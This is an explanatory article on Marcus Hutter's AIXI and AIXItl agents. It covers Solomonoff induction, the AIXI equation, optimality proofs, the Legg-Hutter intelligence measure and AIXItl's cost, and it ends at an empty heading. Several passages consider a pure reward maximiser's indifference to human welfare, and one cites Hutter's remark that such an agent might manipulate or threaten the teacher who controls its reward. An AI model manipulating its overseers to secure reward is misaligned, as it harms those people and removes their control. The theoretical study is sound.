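# AIXI and AIXItl: the ideal reward-maximising agent, and whether it would care about human welfare

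## Reward-seeking agents and universal prediction before AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that collects as much reward as possible in any environment that a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 and refined it over the following years, together with AIXItl, a variant that a computer could run in principle. No computer can run AIXI itself, but researchers can use it to prove results about an agent that has unlimited computing power and is limited only by what it has experienced so far. Since 2003 some writers have argued that such an agent would remove humans whenever that raised its reward.

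AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that already has the right probabilities for what its environment will do. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the early 1960s, supplies probabilities when they aren't known in advance.

### The loop of actions and percepts

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts with an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent sends an action and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

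Hutter models the agent and the environment as computers that share two tapes, one for the agent's actions and one for the percepts the environment sends it. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. They can therefore affect each other only through actions and percepts, and the environment cannot change the agent's program. This is an idealisation, since any physical machine is part of the world it acts on.

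The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards. If the environment behaves in one fixed way, each policy produces one history and therefore one total, and the best policy is the one with the highest total. If there is uncertainty, the total becomes an average over the possibilities:

V(p) = Σ μ(q) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

Here p is a policy, q is a possible environment, μ(q) is the probability of q, and r₁ to rₘ are the rewards from following p in q for m cycles. V(p) is the policy's expected total reward. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts.

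An agent's horizon can change which action it chooses. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing later, while another gives nothing immediately and a reward of 3 on the next step with probability one half. An agent with a one-step horizon takes the first action, but an agent with a two-step horizon takes the second because its expected reward is 1.5. Hutter's example is chess with a single reward at the end of a won game. An agent that looks only one move ahead would play very badly, even if someone refined the reward by counting pieces.

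To find the best action over a longer horizon, one works backwards from the last cycle, averaging over possible percepts and picking the best action wherever the agent has a choice. Averaging and choosing must alternate, as percepts and actions do, because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then.

### Environments that remember

Much work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes that the present state contains everything that matters for what happens next. This is called the Markov assumption, and a chess position nearly satisfies it. Hutter drops the assumption and lets each percept depend on the whole history. For example, a lock may open because of a code the agent entered a thousand cycles earlier, or a person may refuse to cooperate because of something the agent did last year.

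This generality makes learning harder. If the whole history counts as the state, no state ever occurs twice, so the agent cannot return to a situation and try something else. It also cannot try everything, because Hutter has in mind a lifetime of up to about 2³² (four billion) cycles and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and percept. The agent has to apply what it learns in one situation to others, and it can do so only with assumptions about which environments are likely.

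The framework still needs this generality to cover people, because they remember. Hutter expects that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates. A person's health, wishes and survival would then be facts about the environment, just as the position of a chess piece is.

### Weighing possible environments

When the true probabilities are unknown, a Bayesian uses a weighted average of the probabilities assigned by candidate environments. Each candidate starts with a weight, called its prior. After every observation, the Bayesian multiplies each weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so they sum to one.

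Suppose a device that shows heads or tails is either a fair coin or a mechanism that always shows heads, and each explanation has a prior of 1/2. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 under the fair coin and 1 under the mechanism. Multiplying by the priors gives weights of 1/16 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/9 and 8/9. The probability of a fourth head is then 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or 17/18. If tails appears instead, the mechanism's weight falls to zero and stays there.

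*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls such a weighted average a Bayes mixture and stresses that it can predict well without settling on one explanation. The true environment must be among the candidates, and someone must choose the priors. Choosing the candidates and priors was easy in the example, but it is most of the problem for an agent that might face any environment.

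### Program length and the universal prior

Solomonoff handled both choices with a theoretical computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given its description, and so can run any program. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and a program's length is its number of bits.

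Program length gives a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random number of one thousand digits. A short loop prints the first, while a program for the second has to contain the digits themselves. The measure carries the name of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, but Solomonoff had the idea first, as Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount. He needed it as an aid to prediction. (A different universal machine gives different lengths, and critics of AIXI later made much of this.)

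*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) uses the lengths of a universal machine's inputs to determine the prior probabilities of its outputs. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), written in the mid-1980s but put online much later, explains this most clearly, using coin flips. If the machine's program is a sequence of fair coin flips, the universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

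A particular 3-bit program comes up with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and a particular 5-bit program with probability 1/32. Suppose, unrealistically, that these are the only two programs whose output agrees with everything observed so far. Their weights sum to 4/32 + 1/32 = 5/32. Dividing each weight by that sum gives 0.8 for the shorter program and 0.2 for the longer one. If the shorter program prints a 1 next and the longer one prints a 0, the forecast is a 1 with probability 0.8. If the next bit turns out to be a 0, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one's share of the weight rises to 1.

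In general the sum runs over every program p that makes the machine print a string beginning with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum includes only minimal programs, so it ignores any program that merely adds bits to the end of one already in it. This keeps the total finite, which had been a problem in Solomonoff's first report, in 1960. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if each gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, every length adds 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. The predicted probability that x continues with y is M(xy)/M(x).

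The prior combines two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts, since every program that fits has a nonzero weight. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, which reflects William of Ockham's preference for the simplest explanation. Noisy sources need no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

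M is a semimeasure, meaning its probabilities may sum to less than one. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more, so they count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). If M(x) is 0.50, M(x0) might be 0.20 and M(x1) 0.25, with the remaining 0.05 coming from programs that print nothing after x. Gács and Vitányi report that this bothered Solomonoff, who kept arguing for rescaling the numbers to sum to one.

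### What Solomonoff proved

By its own account, the 1964 paper had few rigorous results. The theorem that justified the method came in 1978. In the theorem's simplest case, the source follows a fixed computable rule, such as emitting the binary digits of π.

Suppose the shortest program for the source is 100 bits long. Because of that program alone, M assigns the true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the sequence grows. This probability is the product of the probabilities M gave to each symbol that appeared. Whenever M gives the true next symbol a probability below one half, the product shrinks by more than half. The product can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so such errors happen fewer than 100 times in the whole infinite sequence. Hutter derives a related bound on the size of the errors. The squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the true symbol, summed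 over all time, is at most ½ ln 2 × K, where K is the length of the shortest program in bits. In this example, the bound is about 35.

For a source that involves chance, the universal forecasts approach the true probabilities. The expected sum of squared differences is again at most about ½ ln 2 times the complexity of the source, apart from a fixed constant. Because this sum is finite, the predictor makes only finitely many large errors, with probability one, on any computable source. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence with the digits of π in the even positions and random digits in the odd ones. The forecasts approach certainty on the even positions and one half on the odd ones. Solomonoff compared this bounded total error with that of conventional statistical methods, which keeps growing with the logarithm of the amount of data.

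The guarantee is strong, but it has limits that matter for an agent. It does not limit how late the last large error can come, and it does not cover sources that no program can generate. It also assumes that forecasts do not affect what comes next, whereas an agent's actions do. Hutter found that no equally strong bound on lost reward can hold for agents in general.

### Why no program can compute the prior

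To compute M(x) exactly, one would have to find every program whose output begins with x. One can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding the weight of each one that succeeds. The total approaches M(x) from below, but one can never know how much is still missing, because there is no general method for determining whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print something.

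No computable method can eventually succeed on all computable sources. For any computable predictor that always produces a forecast, we can build a source that runs the predictor and then emits whichever symbol the predictor rated less likely. The source is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor does badly on it at every step. Solomonoff accepted that completeness, his word for the ability to find any describable regularity in the data, requires incomputability, and pointed out that approximations are always possible. Gács and Vitányi consider it a fair criticism that the predictor belongs to a different category from the sources it predicts.

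### Indifference to welfare

An agent is indifferent to human welfare if welfare affects its choices only through expected reward. Every agent that maximises V(p) is indifferent in this sense, because V contains only probabilities and rewards. Welfare can still greatly affect what such an agent does. Suppose one action yields a reward of 10 and injures someone, while another yields 9.9 and injures nobody. The agent takes the first. If a supervisor deducts 1 from the reward for any injury, it takes the second. Hutter intended humans to use reward in this way to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

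A hostile agent would accept a lower reward to hurt people, and a benevolent one would accept a lower reward to spare them. An indifferent agent would do neither. If a harmful and a harmless policy have exactly the same expected reward, V gives no ground for choosing between them. Hutter suggests breaking ties by taking whichever policy comes first in a fixed alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with anyone's interests.

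An agent that is indifferent to people's welfare can still know what they want. If an agent injures someone because it forecasts human reactions poorly, more experience would correct the problem. Solomonoff's theorem gives some reason to expect that a universal predictor would learn to forecast people well, to the extent that their behaviour is computable and appears in its percepts. Its forecasts might include what people wish for and how they will respond if they do not get it. An indifferent agent uses these forecasts to estimate reward. More data would improve the probabilities in V, but would not add welfare to the rewards that V sums.

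The definition alone doesn't settle whether indifference is dangerous, because that depends on which actions bring the most reward. Hutter treated the matter as unsettled in 2012. He imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, released into society, and listed questions about how it would behave. He thought some of them must be investigated rigorously before anyone risked the experiment. One question was whether pure reward maximisers would be killers or would be friendly, possibly as an extension of self-interest.

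## How Hutter defined AIXI, 2000 to 2007

Hutter introduced the agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, but that designers usually know neither the goal a system will pursue nor the environment it will work in. His proposal therefore specified neither. The agent would receive its goal as a reward in each cycle, and would use Solomonoff's prior in place of the unknown environment.

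Hutter thought AI lacked an exact definition of its problem, and that more computing power would not supply one. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess is trivial because the rules define a win. He argued that driving a car or surviving in the wild would still not be trivial, because those problems are hard even to state exactly. He offered AIXI as an exact statement of the whole AI problem.

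The 2000 paper claimed "strong arguments" that the agent was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Unbiased here means that the agent assumes nothing about its environment except that some program could generate it. To support the claim, Hutter translated familiar problems into the framework. In chess, for example, AIXI starts without the rules and has to learn them from experience. Another class of problems covers any search for the best of many candidates, including paintings that a human judges. He said that AIXI "formally" solves all of these, and explained in a footnote that a formal solution is a rigorous definition that picks out one answer. No computer needs to be able to run it. (The same paper contained AIXItl.)

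Hutter set out the theory at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 he called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, while granting that it was more a definition than an algorithm. He expected it to learn any task that can be learned, and "likely" better than any other unbiased agent, though he had not proved that it would outperform them.

### The equation

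Suppose the agent has reached cycle k and will live until cycle m. AIXI's next action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The brackets directly after each max or Σ show what it ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The last sum includes only those programs q for which

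U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

where U is a universal Turing machine. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, which here means from right to left.

Each complete sequence of events consists of everything that has happened so far, followed by one possible future up to cycle m. A program q counts towards a sequence if U, running q with the sequence's actions as input, prints exactly the sequence's percepts. Because all the sequences share the same past, a program that would have printed even one past percept differently is permanently excluded, and this exclusion is the only way AIXI learns.

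Each surviving program contributes a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. This is Solomonoff's prior, except that the programs receive the agent's actions as input. Hutter leaves the weights unscaled because rescaling would multiply every action's score by the same amount, so the same action would still score highest.

The formula then multiplies this weight by the total reward from cycle k to cycle m. The total excludes earlier rewards because the agent can no longer change them.

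The alternating max and Σ operators represent the usual calculation backwards from the last cycle. The rightmost pair covers cycle m, the pair before it covers cycle m − 1, and so on back to the present. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, ten cycles give 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. After the agent acts and receives a real percept, it repeats the calculation with a history that is one cycle longer.

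The name AIXI comes from the Greek letter ξ (xi), which Hutter used for the universal prior over environments. He first called the agent AIξ. Replacing ξ with the true probabilities μ gives AIμ, an agent that knows from the start how its environment works. Hutter judged how well AIXI does by comparing it with AIμ.

### When exploring pays

Suppose only two programs fit the past: A, which is 3 bits long, and B, which is 5 bits long. As before, their weights of 1/8 and 1/32 rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, while going right gives 0 in A and 1 in B.

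With one cycle to live, left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 0.2, so the agent goes left. Over m cycles, always going left earns 0.5m. The alternative is to go right once and act on what that reveals. In A the agent receives 0, concludes that it is in A, and goes left from then on, for a total of 0.5(m − 1). In B it receives 1 and keeps going right, for a total of m. The expected total is

0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2 × m = 0.6m − 0.4

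This is more than 0.5m only when m is greater than 4. At m = 4, both plans earn 2. Over 100 cycles, trying right once earns 59.6 on average, while always going left earns 50. AIXI therefore explores immediately if its lifetime is longer than four cycles and never explores if it is shorter than four.

The agent explores without a bonus for curiosity in the equation, because the alternation of max and Σ lets its later actions depend on what it has seen. If it had to fix all its actions in advance, it would never explore, because going right once and then left would earn 0.2 + 0.5(m − 1) on average, which is less than the 0.5m from always going left. An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would earn an average of 0.8 × 0.5m + 0.2 × m, or 0.6m. AIXI earns 0.4 less on average because its first move right has a 0.8 probability of losing 0.5.

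The lifetime m can therefore change what the agent does, and Hutter considered it the only significant arbitrary choice in the definition. Discounting future rewards by a constant factor per cycle is an alternative, but the factor sets another arbitrary time scale. An infinite lifetime avoids choosing a number, but the agent may then never collect any reward. Hutter's example is a job in which s days of uninterrupted work earn s² days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for 10 days and then resting for 100. The longer it has to live, the longer it should work first. If it lives forever, it can always gain by postponing the holiday, so it works forever. AIμ fails in the same way, so ignorance of the environment is not the cause. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of m would matter much if m was large and simple to describe.

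### What the equation values

Reward appears in the equation in two places. It is part of the percepts that a program has to reproduce, where it serves as evidence about the environment, as observations do. It is also in the sum rₖ + … + rₘ, which is the only thing that makes one future better than another. Observations are not in the sum, so they matter only if they help the agent forecast reward.

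The equation uses only the length of each program q and the percepts it prints, and no term refers to people or to the state of the outside world. Suppose q simulates a town and its inhabitants in detail and prints what a camera in the main square would record. Another program of the same length that printed the same percepts without simulating any inhabitants would contribute exactly as much. An event in the town that never affects a percept cannot affect the score of any action. An event that affects the camera image but no reward can change the agent's forecasts, but it does not make a future any better or worse.

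The definition also leaves out the designer's intention. If a teacher means to reward correct answers but presses the button by mistake, that reward still counts in full. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the agent's goal as fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one. An animal trainer can teach many tricks with the same treats, and whoever controls the reward can likewise attach it to almost any task. This is a good answer to the complaint that AIXI can pursue only one goal. It also means that the designer's wishes can reach the agent only through percepts and can motivate it only through reward. Hutter noted that the agent might manipulate or threaten the teacher who sends the reward.

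### What Hutter could prove about its performance

Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than 100 errors on a sequence that a 100-bit program can generate. Hutter showed with two examples why no such guarantee is possible for agents.

In one example, one of N actions always gives a reward of 1, and the others always give 0. The agent can only try the actions one by one, and in some environment of this kind it tries the right one last, after N − 1 failures. Specifying the right action takes about log₂ N bits, so an agent can make around 2¹⁰⁰ mistakes in an environment that takes about 100 bits to describe. The predictor makes far fewer mistakes because it receives the right answer after every error, while an agent that picks a wrong action learns only that this action was wrong.

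His other example is known as heaven and hell. The agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. In one environment action 0 leads to heaven, and in another action 1 does. An agent that does not know which environment it is in ends up in hell in one of them, however intelligent it is.

Hutter proved that AIXI's forecasts approach the true probabilities along the history it actually produces. The result does not cover forecasts about actions it never takes. In the earlier example, an agent that always goes left predicts its reward of 0.5 perfectly but never learns what reward it would get by going right. In environment B, it therefore misses half the available reward.

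He therefore looked for weaker guarantees and proved three in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). They apply to any agent that maximises expected reward under a weighted mixture of environments. AIXI is the case where the mixture contains every environment that a program can generate, weighted by program length.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI's policy is Pareto optimal because it has, by definition, the highest weighted average of rewards. Every environment has a weight above zero, so a policy that did better than AIXI in one environment and no worse in the others would have a higher average, which is impossible. The table gives the totals for three policies in the earlier example over 100 cycles.

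| Policy | Total in A | Total in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Right once, then adapt | 49.5 | 100 | 59.6 |
| Always right | 0 | 100 | 20 |

Always going right is not Pareto optimal, because the adapting policy does better in A and equally well in B. The other two policies are Pareto optimal, although one earns much less on average. Hutter presented Pareto optimality as necessary for a policy to be optimal, and later work showed that it rules out even fewer policies than he thought.

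Balanced Pareto optimality is a stronger condition. Another policy may do better than AIXI's in some environments, but its total weighted gains cannot exceed its total weighted losses. Switching from the adapting policy to always going left gains 0.5 in A, or 0.4 after weighting, and loses 50 in B, or 10 after weighting.

The weights in this comparison come from AIXI's prior, so the guarantee is weak for complex environments. A rival policy that loses 1 unit of reward in an environment with weight 2⁻¹⁰ could gain up to 1,024 units in one with weight 2⁻²⁰. If describing the real world requires a long program, another policy could do far better than AIXI there without violating balanced Pareto optimality.

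The third property is self-optimisation. An agent is self-optimising if its average reward per cycle approaches that of the best policy for the true environment as its lifetime grows. The heaven and hell example shows that no agent can achieve this in every computable environment. But Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, then so is the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of that class.

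To prove this, he compared the mixture agent with a policy known to be self-optimising. The mixture agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most the other policy's weighted average shortfall, divided by the weight of the true environment. If the other policy's shortfall per cycle shrinks to zero, so does the mixture agent's. If the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however, this could take an extremely long time.

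The result covers ergodic Markov environments, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and some policy returns to every state again and again, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter showed that a crude policy is good enough there. It acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. For a lifetime of a million cycles, the random phase lasts about 10,000 cycles, or 1%. The error in the estimates is also around 1%, ignoring constants that depend on the environment, and both percentages shrink as the lifetime grows.

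AIXI considers all computable environments, including heaven and hell, so this theorem does not prove that it is self-optimising. In 2012 Hutter therefore attributed the property to "a variant" of AIXI. If anything in the real world can be permanently lost, as a human life can, then the real world is not ergodic either.

Hutter printed his main statement, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", as a claim rather than a theorem, and it remained a conjecture. He meant that no program could learn significantly faster, counted in cycles. He also suggested that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians already do this with slot machines whose odds they do not know. They choose a prior over the odds and call the policy that maximises expected winnings optimal. AIXI is likewise optimal only relative to its prior.

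All of these results measure performance in reward, so none of them limits how AIXI may treat people.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

The 2000 paper also ranked agents by intelligence. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected future reward under the universal prior is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest, but the ranking cannot compare two policies if each does better after some histories. Legg and Hutter replaced this ranking with a single numerical score for each agent.

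They began by collecting informal definitions from psychologists, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ ranges over computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The sum includes only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so there is no need to choose a lifetime or a discount. With a discount, each discount rate would give a different measure of intelligence.

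The two environments from the earlier example show how the measure works. Suppose each lasts ten cycles and all rewards are divided by ten, so no total exceeds 1. Always going left earns 0.5 in both environments and contributes 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078, to Υ. The policy that tries right once earns 0.45 in A and 1 in B, and contributes 0.45/8 + 1/32, or about 0.088.

Legg and Hutter compared several kinds of agent. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do extremely well in the environment that represents chess and badly almost everywhere else, so its score would be very low. A simple learner that kept a table of which action was best rewarded after each observation could score higher, because it would exploit simple regularities in a great many environments. Remembering more of the past and planning further ahead would raise the score again. They illustrated planning with a playground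 slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb.

AIXI gets the highest possible score because Υ is an agent's expected total reward when environments are weighted by 2^(−K), and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises expected total reward under essentially those weights. Legg and Hutter were open about this connection. They derived Υ from the earlier ranking, which Hutter had built to match AIXI's equation. The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is therefore only as convincing as the claim that Υ measures intelligence. Because Υ counts only reward, an agent that harms people to get more of it scores higher than one that refrains, other things being equal.

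The measure is attractive because it applies to any system with inputs and outputs, makes no reference to human abilities, and puts simple agents in a sensible order. Both men have kept to this general picture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still describes universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Nobody can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

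The choice of weights is more controversial. Legg and Hutter justified favouring simple environments by pointing to intelligence tests, which ask people to continue sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. They accepted that the simplest explanation can be wrong. In another of their examples, a man offers you twenty $10 notes one at a time, and hands over each note if you say yes. Saying yes to the thirteenth would be the intelligent choice, even if he secretly planned to shoot you for it.

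*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Ockham's preference for simplicity as a basis for the formula. The disagreement matters because the weights given to environments affect which agent ranks first. If A and B had weights of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, always going left for ten cycles would earn 5 on average, while trying right once would earn 4.775.

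## AIXItl and the cost of running it, 2000 to 2007

No computer can run AIXI, because its equation uses the universal prior, which no program can compute exactly. A computer that tried would never finish the sum for a single action, because there would always be programs that had printed nothing so far but might still print the right percepts.

A program could still keep improving an estimate of AIXI's action. Hutter believed that the estimates would eventually settle on the right action, although nobody could know when they had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program is certain to settle on it even in this weak sense, though one can settle on actions within any chosen margin of the best. Hutter considered the convergence far too slow to be useful in any case, so he designed AIXItl, in which l limits a program's length and t limits its running time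 per cycle.

### A simpler version that Hutter rejected

Hutter considered and rejected the obvious way to make AIXI computable, which is to limit its hypotheses. This design would keep the equation but include only environments that a program of at most l bits can generate within t steps. Some descriptions of AIXItl fit this rejected design.

The agent would still plan by working through every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. Even ten cycles can give about a million sequences, and the agent would need probabilities for all of them from up to 2ˡ environments. For chess, Hutter could show only that this agent would do better than brute-force players, which play very poorly when given a reasonable time per move. The comparison also covered only agents that restart their calculations every cycle, and he doubted that any AI system of practical interest works like that.

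AIXItl searches over policies instead. Each of its programs is a complete agent that reads the history and proposes an action using its own method. One might play chess by searching ahead, and another by following memorised openings. AIXItl runs all of them and acts on the best proposal. Hutter compared this to the old idea of typing monkeys, one of whom eventually writes Shakespeare. He said his own contribution was the rule for picking out the right one.

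### Why programs must prove their claims

A program's ideal score is the expected reward, under the universal prior, that it would earn if it stayed in control from now until the horizon. AIXItl cannot compute this score, so each program must estimate its own. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and its estimate, called its claim, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim.

Without any check, a program could win by boasting. A very short program could print action 0 and a claim of 10¹⁰⁰ in every cycle. It would outbid every honest program, and AIXItl would take action 0 for the rest of its life. Hutter therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that it never overstates its expected reward. He calls such a program a valid approximation. For every cycle k and every possible history, it must satisfy

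wₖ ≤ Vₖ

where wₖ is the program's claim and Vₖ is the expected reward of its own policy. A program may understate its reward as much as it likes.

A program that never overstates its expected reward can still give a useful estimate, because it can build the estimate up from below. In the earlier example of environments A (3 bits) and B (5 bits), going left always gives a reward of 0.5, while going right gives 0 in A and 1 in B. Suppose ten cycles remain and a program has confirmed only that A fits the history. It can report 5 × 1/8, or 0.625, for always going left. If rewards are never negative, any other environment that fits can only add to this figure.

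If the program also has time to confirm B, it can claim 4.5/8 + 10/32, or 0.875, for trying right once and adapting. Always going left would be worth 0.781, so AIXItl would go right. But if no admitted program can prove within t steps that B fits, the best claim is 0.625 and AIXItl goes left. With enough time, provable claims can get arbitrarily close to the true optimum. Hutter therefore expected AIXItl to behave like AIXI, "in some sense", as all its limits grow.

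A program can take an environment into account without running it. For example, a short program for the digits of π may be slow, while a longer one is fast. The short program has far more weight under the universal prior, but an agent that can prove the two equivalent can forecast with the fast one and calculate the weight from the short one. AIXItl can therefore include environments that need far more than t steps to run, which the rejected version would have left out.

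The proofs concern only reward, so a policy that injures people can pass the test as easily as one that does not. AIXItl is therefore as indifferent to human welfare as AIXI.

### The algorithm

Besides l and t, Hutter sets a third limit, lₚ, on the length of proofs. AIXItl goes through the first three steps once, before its first action:

1. Write out every string of lₚ bits and check whether it encodes a proof, in a fixed system of logic, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
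2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If it has not produced a claim and an action within t steps of a cycle, stop it and record a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.

It then repeats the next three steps in every cycle:

4. Give each program the latest action and percept, and let it continue its computation from the previous cycle.
5. Select the program with the highest claim.
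6. Send that program's action to the environment and receive the next percept.

The programs must be given the actions AIXItl took, because another program will usually have chosen them. AIXItl keeps considering a program that would have acted differently, since it may have the best proposal later.

The algorithm is short. Its length grows only with the logarithm of l × t × lₚ, because it contains the three limits and the instructions for generating programs and proofs, but not the programs themselves.

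### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter's theorem covers any program that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most lₚ bits that it never overstates its expected reward. In every cycle, and after every possible history, AIXItl's claimed reward is at least as high as the program's. Hutter calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent". The theorem holds because AIXItl adopts the highest claim from a set that includes that program's.

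The theorem about AIXItl does not establish that the agent is as good as the best program of its size, though this is a common summary. Hutter encouraged this reading. The abstract of his shorter paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), calls AIXItl "superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent" and does not mention proofs. His longer account repeats the claim for "every job", apart from the extra computing time, but also lists several reasons why the theorem does not establish it.

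One reason is that a program may act well without being able to justify its actions. A chess program, for example, might have excellent judgement but no way to derive a lower bound on its expected reward. The highest bound it can prove may be 0, and AIXItl would then ignore its moves whenever another program could prove a higher one. Hutter doubted that good decisions and justification are ever completely separate above a certain level of complexity, but he accepted that the justification might not translate into a reasonable estimate of expected reward. There may also be programs that never overstate their reward but have no proof of this, or only a proof longer than lₚ bits. AIXItl discards these before it starts.

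Even among admitted programs, the theorem compares claimed rewards, not the rewards AIXItl earns. Suppose program P can lead the agent through a tunnel to a reward of 10. In the first cycle P claims 10, and AIXItl follows it into the tunnel. In the second cycle P cannot finish its calculation in time, so its claim falls to 0, while program Q claims 1 for turning back. AIXItl turns back and earns 1, although P would have earned 10 if it had stayed in control. The theorem still holds, because neither program overstated its reward and AIXItl had the highest claim in both cycles.

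Hutter gave a related warning about chess, where it is hard to take over another player's game halfway through and usually better to change players between games. He expected few problems if the agent's tasks divide into separate episodes, like chess games, but he had no general solution.

### The cost of one cycle

The theorem gives a computing time per cycle of the order of 2ˡ × t, since there are about 2ˡ programs and each may run for t steps. With l = 100 bits and t = one million steps, each cycle takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The table shows how the computing time changes with l when t stays at one million.

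| Maximum program length | Steps per cycle | Time at 10¹⁸ steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 40 billion years |

A computer a million times faster would still take 40,000 years per action with programs limited to 100 bits, which is only about twelve characters of ordinary text. A program of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits, and 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ has more than 2,400 digits.

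These figures are upper limits, because AIXItl runs only the programs that pass the proof stage. But a program can pass by always outputting a value estimate of 0, which makes it a valid approximation whatever else it does. The number of admitted programs should therefore still roughly double with each extra bit of program length, as long as lₚ is large enough to allow the proofs.

The preparation takes even longer, on the order of lₚ² × 2 to the power of lₚ steps, and lₚ has to be much larger than l because a proof about a program must at least specify the program. If lₚ were 1,000 bits, AIXItl would need about 10³⁰⁷ steps before its first action. It prepares only once, so over an infinite lifetime the preparation would not affect the average computation time per cycle. Over any realistic lifetime, the preparation would take up most of the computation time, and Hutter conceded that this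 limits the practical significance of the bound per cycle.

Hutter gave the example of RSA encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published number n, but decrypting it requires the two prime factors of n. Decryption is easy for AIXI because its definition ignores computing time, and it needs hardly any more data since n already determines the factors. AIXItl has to search for them. In theory, a long enough preparation would find the factors once and for all, but Hutter wrote that no practical amount of time would be sufficient.

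Hutter had found a way to avoid the factor 2ˡ, but it added an even larger fixed overhead. He thought that removing the factor without giving up universality would almost certainly be very difficult. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) described computable agents without AIXItl's limit on program length or its fixed time-out. "More powerful" here means that the agents cover a wider range of programs, not that they run faster.

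### A game that AIXItl might never learn

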